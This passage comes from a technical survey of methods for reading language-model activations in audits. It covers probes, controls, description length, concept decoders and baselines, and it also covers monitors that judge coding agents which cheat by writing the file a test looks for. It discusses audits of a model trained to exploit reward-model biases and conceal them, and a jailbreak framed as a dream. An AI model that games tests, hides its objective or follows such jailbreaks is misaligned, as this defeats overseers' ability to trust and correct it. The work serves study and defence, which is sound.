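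A control task has to be solvable by the shortcut the builder suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's chain of thought into another run would succeed. Success was more common with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

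Selectivity is harder to interpret when the probe is itself a language model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), such a probe learned 74% of the random tags, which made it look like the least selective in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine a sender who has both the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first block of labels in full, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, and both retrain on everything sent so far. Suppose that there are $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks, and that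 the first block has $n_1$ examples. Let $q_b(y_j \mid x_j)$ be the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$ gives to the correct label $y_j$ of activation $x_j$. The total is then

$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

A label to which the probe gave probability 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave 0.5 costs a full bit. Here is an invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no labels:

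| Block | Real labels: probability of the right answer | Bits | Random labels: probability of the right answer | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | No probe yet | 100 | No probe yet | 100 |
| Next 400 | 0.90 | 61 | 0.60 | 295 |
| Last 500 | 0.95 | 37 | 0.80 | 161 |
| Total | | 198 | | 556 |

The probe can learn both sets of labels, but it needs many more examples for the random ones, which increases the total description length. A second method, the variational code, instead counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights. On ELMo's first layer, the accuracies of a probe with two hidden layers were fairly close, at 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it kept 55 and 35 for the real tags and 272 and 260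 for the random ones.

Description length also distinguished real tags from random ones where selectivity failed. On ELMo's embedding layer, the same probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags still took more bits to encode. Across ten probe designs, description length never put the two tasks in the wrong order, whereas accuracy did so eight times.

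A short description shows that the activations have a strong and simple pattern that matches the labels, but it may not be the pattern the probe's builder intended. For example, if every lie in a dataset follows an instruction to lie, a probe that detects the instruction will compress the labels very well.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for small probes. They take the purpose of a probe to be estimating how much information an activation $R$ contains about a label $T$. With $H$ for entropy and $H_q$ for the probe's average loss, both in bits,

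$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A yes-or-no question with equally common answers has an entropy of one bit. If a linear probe's loss is 0.6 bits, the activations contain at least 0.4 bits about the answer. A larger probe with a loss of 0.3 bits raises that lower bound to 0.7 bits. Because a better probe always gives a tighter bound, Pimentel and colleagues argue that the builder should use the best one available. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language.

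An auditor has more reason to worry about memorisation than a linguist does. A probe that has memorised which cities are in France can correctly label statements about their location whether or not the target model knows where they are.

Pimentel and colleagues also show that a model's activations can't contain more information about the label than the text does, because the model computes them from the text. The sentence "Paris is in France" determines whether it is true, even for someone who has never heard of Paris. This result undermines their own measure, since by that measure a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the target model. They accept that a model may make information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) offers one in which processing can add information, because the measure takes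 into account how much data a reader needs.

Strong and weak probes help answer different questions. If a strong probe fails, that is fairly good evidence that the activations lack the information, but if it succeeds, the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. A weak probe's success suggests that the target model computed most of the answer, though its failure could just mean that the information is in a form the probe can't use. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is still no consensus on how complex a probe should be, and reports results for both linear probes and probes with a hidden layer. An auditor would benefit from asking for both.

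### What each form lets an outsider check

The parameter counts below are for activations with 4,096 entries, the size in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Form | Parameters | What an outsider can check | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,097 | Every weight, and each layer's share of the score | Which of several correlated properties the probe tracks |
| One hidden layer of 256 units | About 1.05 million | Scores and error rates on known cases | Why a score is high, and how much of the work the probe did |
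| Simple attention probe | 8,193 | How much weight each token received | What the activation at that token had picked up from earlier tokens |
| Linear probe on 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features | 32,769, plus about 134 million to compute the features | Each feature's share of the score | Whether the features' labels are right |
| Decoder | Billions | Answers to questions with known answers | How the decoder arrived at an answer |

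Probes can be large. Those in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) combine activations from 12 to 14 layers and have 46 to 86 million parameters.

A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large dictionary. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$, a linear probe on the features computes

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Suppose a probe for deception gives a transcript a score of 3.0, of which 2.8 comes from a feature labelled "concealing information" and 0.2 from one labelled "payments". A reviewer can see directly which features produced the score. If the two contributions were swapped, the reviewer would suspect that the probe was responding to the subject of money. However, the probe can't use anything that the autoencoder leaves out, and the reviewer has to trust the labels, which usually come from another language model.

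### Whether larger readers detect more

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four forms of probe on agents with secret tasks. The simplest two, a linear probe and one with a hidden layer of 256 units, read the same single token at each of six layers. The other two, one that summarises how the activations vary together and a small transformer, combine many tokens and layers. On most of the larger target models, the four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the linear probe scored 0.89, the hidden-layer probe 0.94 and the other two 0.98. The difference between the first two is due to the hidden layer alone, but the further gain could come from the extra tokens, combining layers or greater capacity.

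In other studies, extra capacity did not improve probes and often made them worse. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested whether probes could tell that an agent had read instructions planted by an attacker. Linear probes on a single layer had a mean AUROC of 0.964, and probes with hidden layers of their own did worse. Joining three neighbouring layers lowered the linear score slightly, to 0.956. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes for harmful content did about as well with one layer as with all of them, while small hidden-layer probes did better with one layer than with all.

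The strongest recent case for a larger probe comes from *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations while it was still reasoning. An attention probe was 88% accurate, while a linear probe was 32% accurate, not much better than guessing among four options. An auditor with only the linear probe might have concluded that the activations didn't contain the answer.

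The study also trained an attention probe on random labels. The probe scored 28%, which the study took as a sign that its probes extract information rather than compute it. This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's. A probe of any size should fail it, because random training labels don't help with new questions. In Hewitt and Liang's task, a probe can succeed by memorising, because the same words appear in training and testing.

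Where the probe looks, and how it combines tokens, can matter more than its size. Dimofte and colleagues predicted the next move of an agent in a grid from its activations while it reasoned. They selected tokens at which another tool, which needs no labels, suggested that the model was close to producing a word about direction. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 25%:

| Target model | Tokens | Linear | Hidden layer |
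|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Random | 66% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Selected | 80% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Random | 35% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Selected | 50% | 62% |

For both models, a linear probe on selected tokens beat a hidden-layer probe on random tokens. An outsider can check a list of selected tokens far more easily than a million weights.

Kramár and colleagues found something similar for cyberattack requests disguised with known tricks. Their linear probe missed 70% of these requests when they averaged its token scores. With the same weights, it missed only 3% when they took the maximum of a moving average instead, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Their attention probe missed 2% of the requests and flagged 11% of the harmless conversations, so the larger form was clearly worth using here. But it is harder to reproduce because results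 varied with the random starting weights. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error, so an outsider who retrained the probe once might get a noticeably different one.

Decoders have the most capacity, but on narrow tasks they have only matched linear probes. Bauer and colleagues also warn that a decoder can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text, which is the invoice problem on a larger scale.

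### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, tried to make a decoder's evidence visible. Their Predictive Concept Decoder has an encoder that turns each activation into a short list of concepts, and a decoder that answers questions from the list alone. The target model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For an activation $a$, the encoder computes

$$a' = W_{\mathrm{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

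$W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives the activation a score for each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\mathrm{emb}}$ turns the result back into a list of 4,096 numbers for the decoder. If TopK kept only two, and the scores were 3.1 for "liability", 2.4 for "explosives", 0.7 for "recipes" and 0.2 for "dates", the decoder would receive only the first two. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

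The encoder and decoder first train together on unlabeled web text. Each training passage has three stretches of 16 tokens. The target model reads the first two, the encoder converts its activations on the second into a list of concepts, and the decoder uses that list to predict the third. During a long run, almost a third of the concepts stopped appearing in any list, so Huang and colleagues added a loss that nudges unused concepts towards current activations, which kept over 90% of all concepts in use. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user.

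An auditor can compare each of the decoder's answers with the concepts behind it. For example, Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which is good corroboration because it comes from intervening on Llama itself.

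Another example is less convincing. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, typically citing the user's safety. The researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of its answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included "mentions of legal or formal contexts". But the same label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests too. The question was also leading, because it offered self-interest as a possible answer.

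How much the concept list reduces accuracy depends on the task. On questions about a user's age and gender, a decoder with the list did about as well as one that received the full activations, once it had trained on at least 36 million tokens. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could detect that a trick prompt was about to make Llama give dangerous instructions. When the prompt presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder succeeded 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. With a more complicated trick, removing the list at test time more than tripled the decoder's success rate. Removing the list also gave the best results at revealing that Llama had used a secret hint.

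The labels are only partly reliable. A language model writes each one from the passages where the concept is most active. A second model then uses the label to predict how active the concept will be on new passages, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Some labels have to be interpreted loosely. When Llama assumed that its user was a man, the relevant concepts included one labelled as the token "Jeff" and another as the name "Luis". In another test, the researchers added a concept such as "oceans" to Llama's activations and looked up the closest entries in the dictionary. At least one entry was usually related to the added concept, but the entries for "dog" included one about the characters "(s". An ordinary sparse autoencoder returned more relevant entries on average.

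Even an accurate label may not describe how the decoder uses the concept. The encoder and decoder were trained together, so the decoder may treat "Jeff" as a sign of any male user, much as a natural language autoencoder can develop a private code. An auditor can test this by deleting a concept from the list and asking the question again. If the answer doesn't change, that concept wasn't necessary for it.

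The list doesn't prevent the decoder from working out an answer itself. There are about $2^{196}$ ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768, so each list can carry about 196 bits, plus whatever the strengths add. Encoding one of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, so a single list could in principle encode 11 tokens of the prompt.

### Which form to use

An auditor can use a decoder to suggest a hypothesis and a linear probe to test it. Suppose a decoder suggests that a finetuned model secretly assumes its user is a woman. The auditor collects conversations in which users state their gender, and trains a linear probe on the original model's activations. The auditor then runs the probe on both versions of the model, using new conversations that give no hint of gender. If only the finetuned version scores consistently towards "woman", the result supports the hypothesis. Outsiders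 can check the conversations, the labels and the probe's 4,097 numbers without trusting the decoder.

If the probe finds nothing, the hypothesis may still be right, because finetuning may have moved the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't use. The auditor also needs to count the hypotheses, because if a decoder produces 20 false ones and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, one will pass on average.

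When a miss would do serious harm, the auditor can run a linear probe and a larger probe together and review anything that either one flags. If each has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%, their combined rate is at most 1%.

| Question | Stakes of a miss | Who must verify | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Moderate | Outsiders who can't run the target model | Linear probe, published with its training data and saved activations |
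| Fixed | High | An auditor who can run the target model | Linear probe and a larger probe together |
| Fixed, but a linear probe fails | Any | An auditor who can retrain the reader | Attention probe or small hidden layer, with a control task and description lengths |
| Open | Low | The research team itself | Decoder, with its answers treated as leads |
| Open, with no labelled examples | Moderate | An auditor who wants to see what an answer rests on | Predictive Concept Decoder, with deletion tests |
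| Open | High | People who must justify a decision to others | Decoder to find hypotheses, then a linear probe to test each one |

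## Testing whether a reader adds anything

An accurate reader can still be useless if the auditor could have got the same answer without looking inside the model. For example, a probe that predicts which of a model's answers are wrong may only be detecting hard questions, which anyone can do by reading the questions. To show that a reader is worth having, its builder has to compare it with the best methods that use no activations and measure what it adds to them.

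### Five comparisons

| Compare the reader with | What it uses | What a tie suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on the text | The question, the answer or both, with the same labels as the reader | The reader may be detecting topic, wording or difficulty |
| The target model's output probabilities | How probable the model finds each possible answer | The reader may be repeating confidence that the output already shows |
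| A direct question | The model's reply to "Did you answer truthfully?" | The model isn't hiding the information |
| Written reasoning | The model's chain of thought | The auditor can read the information there |
| Another language model | The whole transcript | The information can be inferred from the text |

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy the question text can explain. The probe read the activation just before a model began its answer and predicted whether the answer would be right. Many question sets mix famous facts with events after the end of the model's training data, so a classifier can do well by detecting mentions of 2025. Kazei therefore included 153 older but obscure questions, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Kazei compared the probe with four classifiers that used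 only features of the question, such as its wording, subject and expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's accuracy was at most 3 points above that of the best classifier, and on the obscure questions it was 2.5 points below.

On Llama 3.2 3B, the same kind of probe beat the same kinds of classifier by 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the margin was almost the same for a larger Qwen model as for the small one. Kazei points out that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly, which may have given it a clearer internal representation of which questions it can't answer. An auditor therefore has to run the comparison on the model being audited. None of the four classifiers was given the model's output probabilities, though, and Llama's margin might shrink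 if they were.

Whether a direct question is a fair comparison depends on the claim being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking a model "Is the preceding transcript from an evaluation?" instead of reading its activations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). They preferred the NLA because the model might answer dishonestly, and because the question lets the model draw inferences from the whole transcript that it had not drawn while responding. The second reason is a reasonable objection when the claim is about what the model represented while responding, but it doesn't apply when researchers only want to know whether a test looks artificial. In that case, they should ask the model directly.

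### The effect of a weak baseline

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, ran models on questions followed by a right or a wrong answer, and used the average difference between the two activations as a direction for correctness. Fifty labelled questions were enough to estimate it. When they used this direction to choose among the options of new questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 80% of a set of school science questions right, compared with 48% when they used its output probabilities. They concluded that the model's internal states contain more information about correctness than its output uses.

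The 48% came from cloze scoring, which shows the model a question without its options and then compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option. A model may give a high probability to "photosynthesis" but a low one to an option that words the same answer as "the process by which plants make sugar". Most people instead list the options with letters and ask the model for a letter. The direction's 80% therefore beats one way of reading the output, which may not be the best one. We can conclude that the activations contain more than the output only if the direction also beats the model's choice among lettered options.

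Armstrong and colleagues report their largest gains, of 38 to 52 points, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But they found the direction using 50 labelled questions from TruthfulQA itself, and the output probabilities did not use those labels. A classifier given only the wording of the answers might also learn a good deal from those 50 questions. When they used the direction from the science questions instead, the gains for the three smallest models were only 5 to 13 points.

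The direction did not help choose among free-form answers. A model wrote five answers to each of a set of trivia questions. Picking the answer that scored highest along the direction gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's most probable answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. The researchers attribute this to the difference in format between these answers and the short ones they used to find the direction.

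### The incremental test

A reader that only matches a baseline may still be useful if it catches different cases. Suppose a text classifier and a probe each catch 80 of 100 wrong answers, with no false alarms. If they catch the same 80, the probe adds nothing. If the probe catches 15 of the 20 that the classifier misses, the two together catch 95. Their separate scores are the same in both cases, so the builder has to test the two together.

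Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the gain from hidden states as

$$\Delta_H = \mathrm{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \mathrm{AUROC}(S^*)$$

where $S^*$ is a baseline built from everything available without activations, and $H$ is a probe's score. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and supplies its catalogue identifier, and the answer is wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task is multiple choice.

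The baseline has five parts: the identifier or letter the model gave, the form of the answer (such as its length), the answer's text, the prompt, and signals from generation, such as token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. Li and colleagues fitted a separate classifier to each part, then trained another to combine the five scores. They trained the combining classifier on scores from examples that the five had not trained on, since otherwise it would have given the most weight to whichever had overfitted most. To measure the gain from the probe, they added its score as a sixth input and retrained the combining classifier, leaving the other five scores unchanged.

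| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Llama, multiple choice, with the full response in the baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The probe alone did much better on the recall task than on multiple choice, but adding it to the baseline helped far less on recall because the baseline was already close to perfect. The gains are more alike as a share of the room left for improvement. With the fuller baseline for Llama, the probe closed between 14% and 17% of the gap to a perfect score in every case. Much of the difference between a gain of 0.002 and one of 0.039 comes from how good the baseline was.

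The last two rows show the effect of an incomplete baseline. Llama tends to explain its choice, but the original baseline saw only the option it chose. Including the explanation cut the gain by about a third while barely changing the combined score. Removing the generation signals raised the gain from hidden states even though the combined detector got worse. A builder who reports only the gain therefore benefits from a poor baseline, and Li and colleagues recommend reporting all four numbers. They also checked that their combined baseline was not appreciably worse than any of its parts, because a badly fitted combination would also inflate the gain.

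A baseline can also be unrealistically strong. On the recall task, a classifier that saw only Qwen's identifiers scored 0.983. The same identifier could appear in both training and test data, so the classifier could memorise which ones were fake. An auditor could not rely on this for unlabelled identifiers. Li and colleagues say their data don't support an estimate for new identifiers. The probe might add more on those, or its performance might also drop.

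### Evidence for hidden knowledge

One way to define hidden knowledge is to compare how well a model's activations and its output rank the same answers. For a question $q$ with a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $B$ of wrong ones, let

$$K_s(q) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}\big[s(q,a) > s(q,b)\big]$$

$K$ is the share of pairs in which the score $s$ puts the correct answer first. The model has hidden knowledge of $q$ if $K$ is higher when $s$ comes from its activations than when it comes from its output probabilities. In three open models answering factual questions from memory, $K$ was on average 40% higher in relative terms when $s$ came from activations, for example 0.7 instead of 0.5. In some cases this internal score ranked the answers perfectly even though the model didn't produce the correct one in 1,000 attempts.

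The result is striking, but the measure tests recognition. The score can rank the correct answer first only if someone has supplied it, so an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't extract it this way. A poor choice of output score also makes the gap look larger.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) trains a linear model to predict statistics from a language model's activations, so it doesn't need candidate answers. After training on a few dozen labelled examples, the linear model was often more accurate than the language model's written answers, particularly for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering. In most cases the method could also estimate figures for small areas after training only on larger ones. Some of the improvement could come from the labels, though, because even a few dozen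 examples show what values are typical. A fair comparison also uses the labels to correct any consistent error in the written estimates.

Question difficulty is another rival explanation, which Kirin (2026) tested directly in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its layers four times for every token, on logic puzzles whose answers were true, false or unknown. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, when the model had not yet stated an answer, and predicted whether its final answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. On 1,164 harder puzzles, however, those probabilities did about as well as the probe once Kirin combined them with simple facts about the question.

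To control for difficulty, Kirin compared two attempts at the same puzzle, one correct and one incorrect. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of the 73 pairs. So it had found something about how the particular attempt was going, although the sample is small and the test was inconclusive on school mathematics. But a language model finetuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which means that much of the information was in the visible text. Once the model solving the puzzles had finished several attempts, the early probe added no measurable information beyond how much those attempts agreed.

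### Evidence against it

Some errors may be undetectable by probes. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) divide hallucinations into two classes. In one, the activations form separate clusters and detection is reliable. In the other, they largely overlap with the activations for factual answers, and standard detection methods fail. The researchers conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. A probe that detects recall would therefore catch a model making something up but miss a false answer the model recalls.

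A probe may predict well without using any information specific to its target model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some used that model's own activations on the question, and others used a different model's. The two kinds did about equally well on standard tests. The researchers suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right. If two models are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions, a probe that perfectly predicted when one was right would also be correct about the other 90% of the time. Questions that only one of the models gets right are therefore a much better test.

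Activations usually contain information about whether an answer is correct, but a good reading of the output recovers most of it. The exceptions, such as Llama 3.2 3B, seem to depend on the model. However, this evidence only concerns ordinary mistakes. When a model has learned to give false answers, its output probabilities favor those answers, as they do for the quirky models when the prompt names Bob. A probe can add much more in these cases, although a stronger model that knows the subject might still do better than either the probe or the output.

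### Whether a description goes beyond the text

Decoders raise a further difficulty because their descriptions can draw on their own training. A description is evidence about the target model only if it contains privileged information, meaning information that comes from the target's activations and isn't available from the input text or the decoder's training.

The simplest part of the test is to give a language model the input text, without any activation, and ask it the same question as the decoder. If the model does as well as the decoder, the benchmark can't show whether the decoder reads activations. This objection applies to most of the decoder benchmarks described so far, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede it for their prediction tasks. A decoder's description may still have value when the model matches it, but someone who has the transcript doesn't need it.

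To separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's, the builder needs cases in which they differ. Suppose a developer finetunes a model to believe that Ghent is the capital of Belgium, and a decoder trained on the original model reads the finetuned model's activation after "The capital of Belgium is". If the description includes Ghent, the information must have come from the activation, because neither the text nor the decoder's knowledge supplies it. If it includes Brussels, the decoder has probably filled in what it already knew. A test that used only true facts would count that answer as a success.

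The builder can also give the decoder another model's activation on the same text. If the description stays much the same, it is about the text. Denamganaï applies the same idea to the judge who reads the descriptions, by swapping in a description from a different conversation.

### NLA descriptions and a monitor's written reasoning

For a monitor, written reasoning is often the most important comparison, because it can be read without an extra tool. In 2026, researchers compared monitors' written reasoning with NLA descriptions on transcripts in which a coding agent had sometimes cheated, for example by writing the file that a test looks for instead of doing the work. The monitors, open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, judged whether the agent had cheated, and the researchers tested whether the monitors' activations contained suspicions that their verdicts left out. The agents' transcripts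 came from other models, so the descriptions were of the monitor's understanding, not the agent's intentions.

A simple word-counting classifier using descriptions from eight evenly spaced points in a transcript improved on the monitor's stated verdict for only one of three datasets. In one example, a run with cheating and an honest run had nearly identical descriptions, both about the command-line output the monitor was reading at the time. The descriptions were more useful when the researchers asked the monitor whether the agent had cheated and took descriptions from the activation at its yes-or-no answer. A classifier trained on those descriptions beat the verdict in all but one of the test sets.

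That comparison favours the descriptions, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples and the verdict involved no such training. A classifier trained the same way on the monitor's chain of thought found more of the missed cheating than the one trained on descriptions. A probe on the activations did best overall. The descriptions revealed some cases that the chain of thought missed, so they may be worth adding to it, but the chain of thought more often revealed cases that the descriptions missed. The same word-counting classifier trained on the transcripts themselves would be a useful further baseline.

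### Audits of the model that exploits reward-model biases

A full audit tests whether a reader helps someone who doesn't know what to look for find a problem. The most common target is the model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit biases in reward models and to hide this.

In the original exercise, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained, and the people who had trained it graded their reports. Three teams had access to the model's internals and a sample of its training data. All three identified the objective by finding the small set of documents that describes the biases. The fourth team could only send prompts through an interface, and failed. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents, but Marks and colleagues showed that an ordinary similarity search over the training data could have found them too. The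 exercise is therefore weak evidence that this use of the autoencoder added anything. Because there were only four teams, of different sizes and backgrounds, the results also can't be used to rank the methods.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of the same model to an automated auditor. They based the auditor on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because that model didn't know about the original exercise. The auditor could always talk to the model it was auditing, and different runs added an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. A run counted as a success if the auditor's report established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the fictional Oxford study in its training documents. With an NLA, the auditor could succeed without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical successful run, the auditor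 prompted a known habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and found NLA descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

The NLA's benefit depended on which training data the auditor could search. When the auditor could search only the pretraining data, which contained the incriminating documents, it usually found them almost at once, and the NLA was close to a distraction. When it could search all the training data, it did worse because it looked mainly in the later stages of training, and here the NLA helped. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the auditor found, but it helped the auditor connect them.

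The researchers extended an earlier grading rubric because it gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals, which is reasonable but favours tools that provide such evidence. They also built the NLA from the suspect model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned about the Oxford study. A description that names the study may come from those weights instead of the activation. This makes little difference to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the suspect model either way, but it matters for the claim that NLAs read activations. Running the same NLA on the original model's activations would help settle where the description comes from.

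*Split Personality Training* instead trains the target model to review its own answers. The reviewer, or "honest persona", is a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model answers a user, so it can't change what the user sees. It then switches on, and the model responds to a prompt for an honest review that ends in PASS or FAIL. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews for training after seeing the model's answers under both a neutral system prompt and one meant to provoke misconduct. If Claude had seen only the final answer, the persona could have learned to imitate an outside reader and become a human simulator.

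The researchers tested this on an open copy of the reward-model exploiter, based on Llama-3.3-70B. Half of the responses exploited a bias and half were clean:

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses caught | Clean responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploiting model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, reading the responses | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The exploiting model with its honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

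The abstract compares the persona's 96% with a baseline of "near 0%", but the two figures measure different things. The 0% is the share of exploiting responses that the model admits to. The same model scores 50% on the average that gives the persona 96%. The persona scores about 24 points higher than a model that only reads the responses. That model wasn't trained as a reviewer, so part of the 24 points may come from the training rather than from inside knowledge. Giving ordinary Llama the same training would separate the two effects. The 96% is also the best result from two to four review prompts, and it comes from a single training run. If 1% of responses were exploiting, only 17% of the persona's FAIL verdicts would be right.

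The written reviews are better evidence than the accuracy. In one, the persona explained that it had added a country's population because its reward model favours such details, and many reviews named the Oxford study. An outside reader could not have known any of this. The reviews show that the model's weights contain the knowledge and that the persona can state it, but not that the model was representing the bias when it wrote the response. The persona might recognise the same bias in somebody else's text, and a simple test would be to ask it to review some.

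On Qwen3-14B, the persona was also more accurate than a linear probe on kinds of misconduct absent from training (90.6% versus 81.0%). The persona did very badly on invented statistics unless its training included them, perhaps because the model often doesn't represent an invented number as false.

| | Human teams | Auditor with an NLA | Split Personality Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Finetuned Claude 3.5 Haiku | Finetuned Claude 3.5 Haiku | Finetuned Llama-3.3-70B |
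| Access | Internals and training data for three teams; prompts only for one | Prompts and an NLA; training data in some runs | The weights, to train an adapter |
| Knew what to look for | No | No | The review prompt names the kind of problem |
| Task | Find the hidden objective | Explain the cause of the behaviour | Judge one response at a time |
| Success | Three of four teams | More often than with the other tools | 96.0%, averaged over exploiting and clean responses |

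These scores aren't comparable. An audit that succeeds once has found the model's objective, while a reviewer that judges 96% of responses correctly may leave an auditor with hundreds of flagged responses and no single explanation for them. The models also differ, and the NLA runs could use any number of conversations to reach one conclusion. A fair comparison would give every method to the same auditor, with the same model, access and budget, and would include runs where the auditor can only talk to the model.

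### A checklist for judging a claimed success

1. **Had the answer already appeared?** In an earlier test, Kirin cut off each response at the line for the final answer, then found that 56% of responses had stated the correct conclusion before it. In a mathematics test, the cut came wherever the correct number first appeared, so the place where the text ended depended on the label.

2. **Do the labels mean what they should?** In the same mathematics test, only 60.6% of responses counted as correct under a limit of 224 tokens. On other problems with a limit of 448, 94.2% of the responses that gave an answer were correct. Many of the "errors" were unfinished answers.

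3. **Did related examples end up on both sides of the split?** All answers to one question belong together, in training or in testing. Confidence intervals should come from resampling questions, since answers to the same question aren't independent.

4. **Did the baselines get the same help?** They need the same labels, a comparable amount of tuning and a sensible way of asking the model.

5. **How many attempts did the reader get?** Kazei's probe is the best of 29 layers and its rival the best of four classifiers, which tilts the comparison slightly towards the probe even if activations add nothing. Kazei therefore warns against reading much into margins of a couple of points.

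6. **What does the reader add to the best combined baseline?** Ask for the baseline, the reader alone, both together and the gain. Ask also how many more bad cases the combination catches at the false-alarm rate that the auditor can afford, because a small gain in AUROC doesn't settle that.

7. **Did the target model write the test material?** Servedio (2025) points out that studies of truthfulness often rely on unrealistic artificial statements, which limits what they show about text that the model generates itself.

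8. **Does the result carry over to other data?** Llama 3.2 3B's probe kept about 81% of its margin on question sets that it had not trained on, while the margins for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B collapsed.

9. **Could the reader have known the answer itself?** For a probe, check its score on a control task. For a decoder, use cases in which its own knowledge would give the wrong answer.

10. **Is the claim about the auditor or about the model?** "This tool helps auditors find problems" needs a comparison with everything else an auditor could do. "The model knew" also needs an intervention, such as changing the activation or an edited description of it and observing whether the model's behaviour changes to match.
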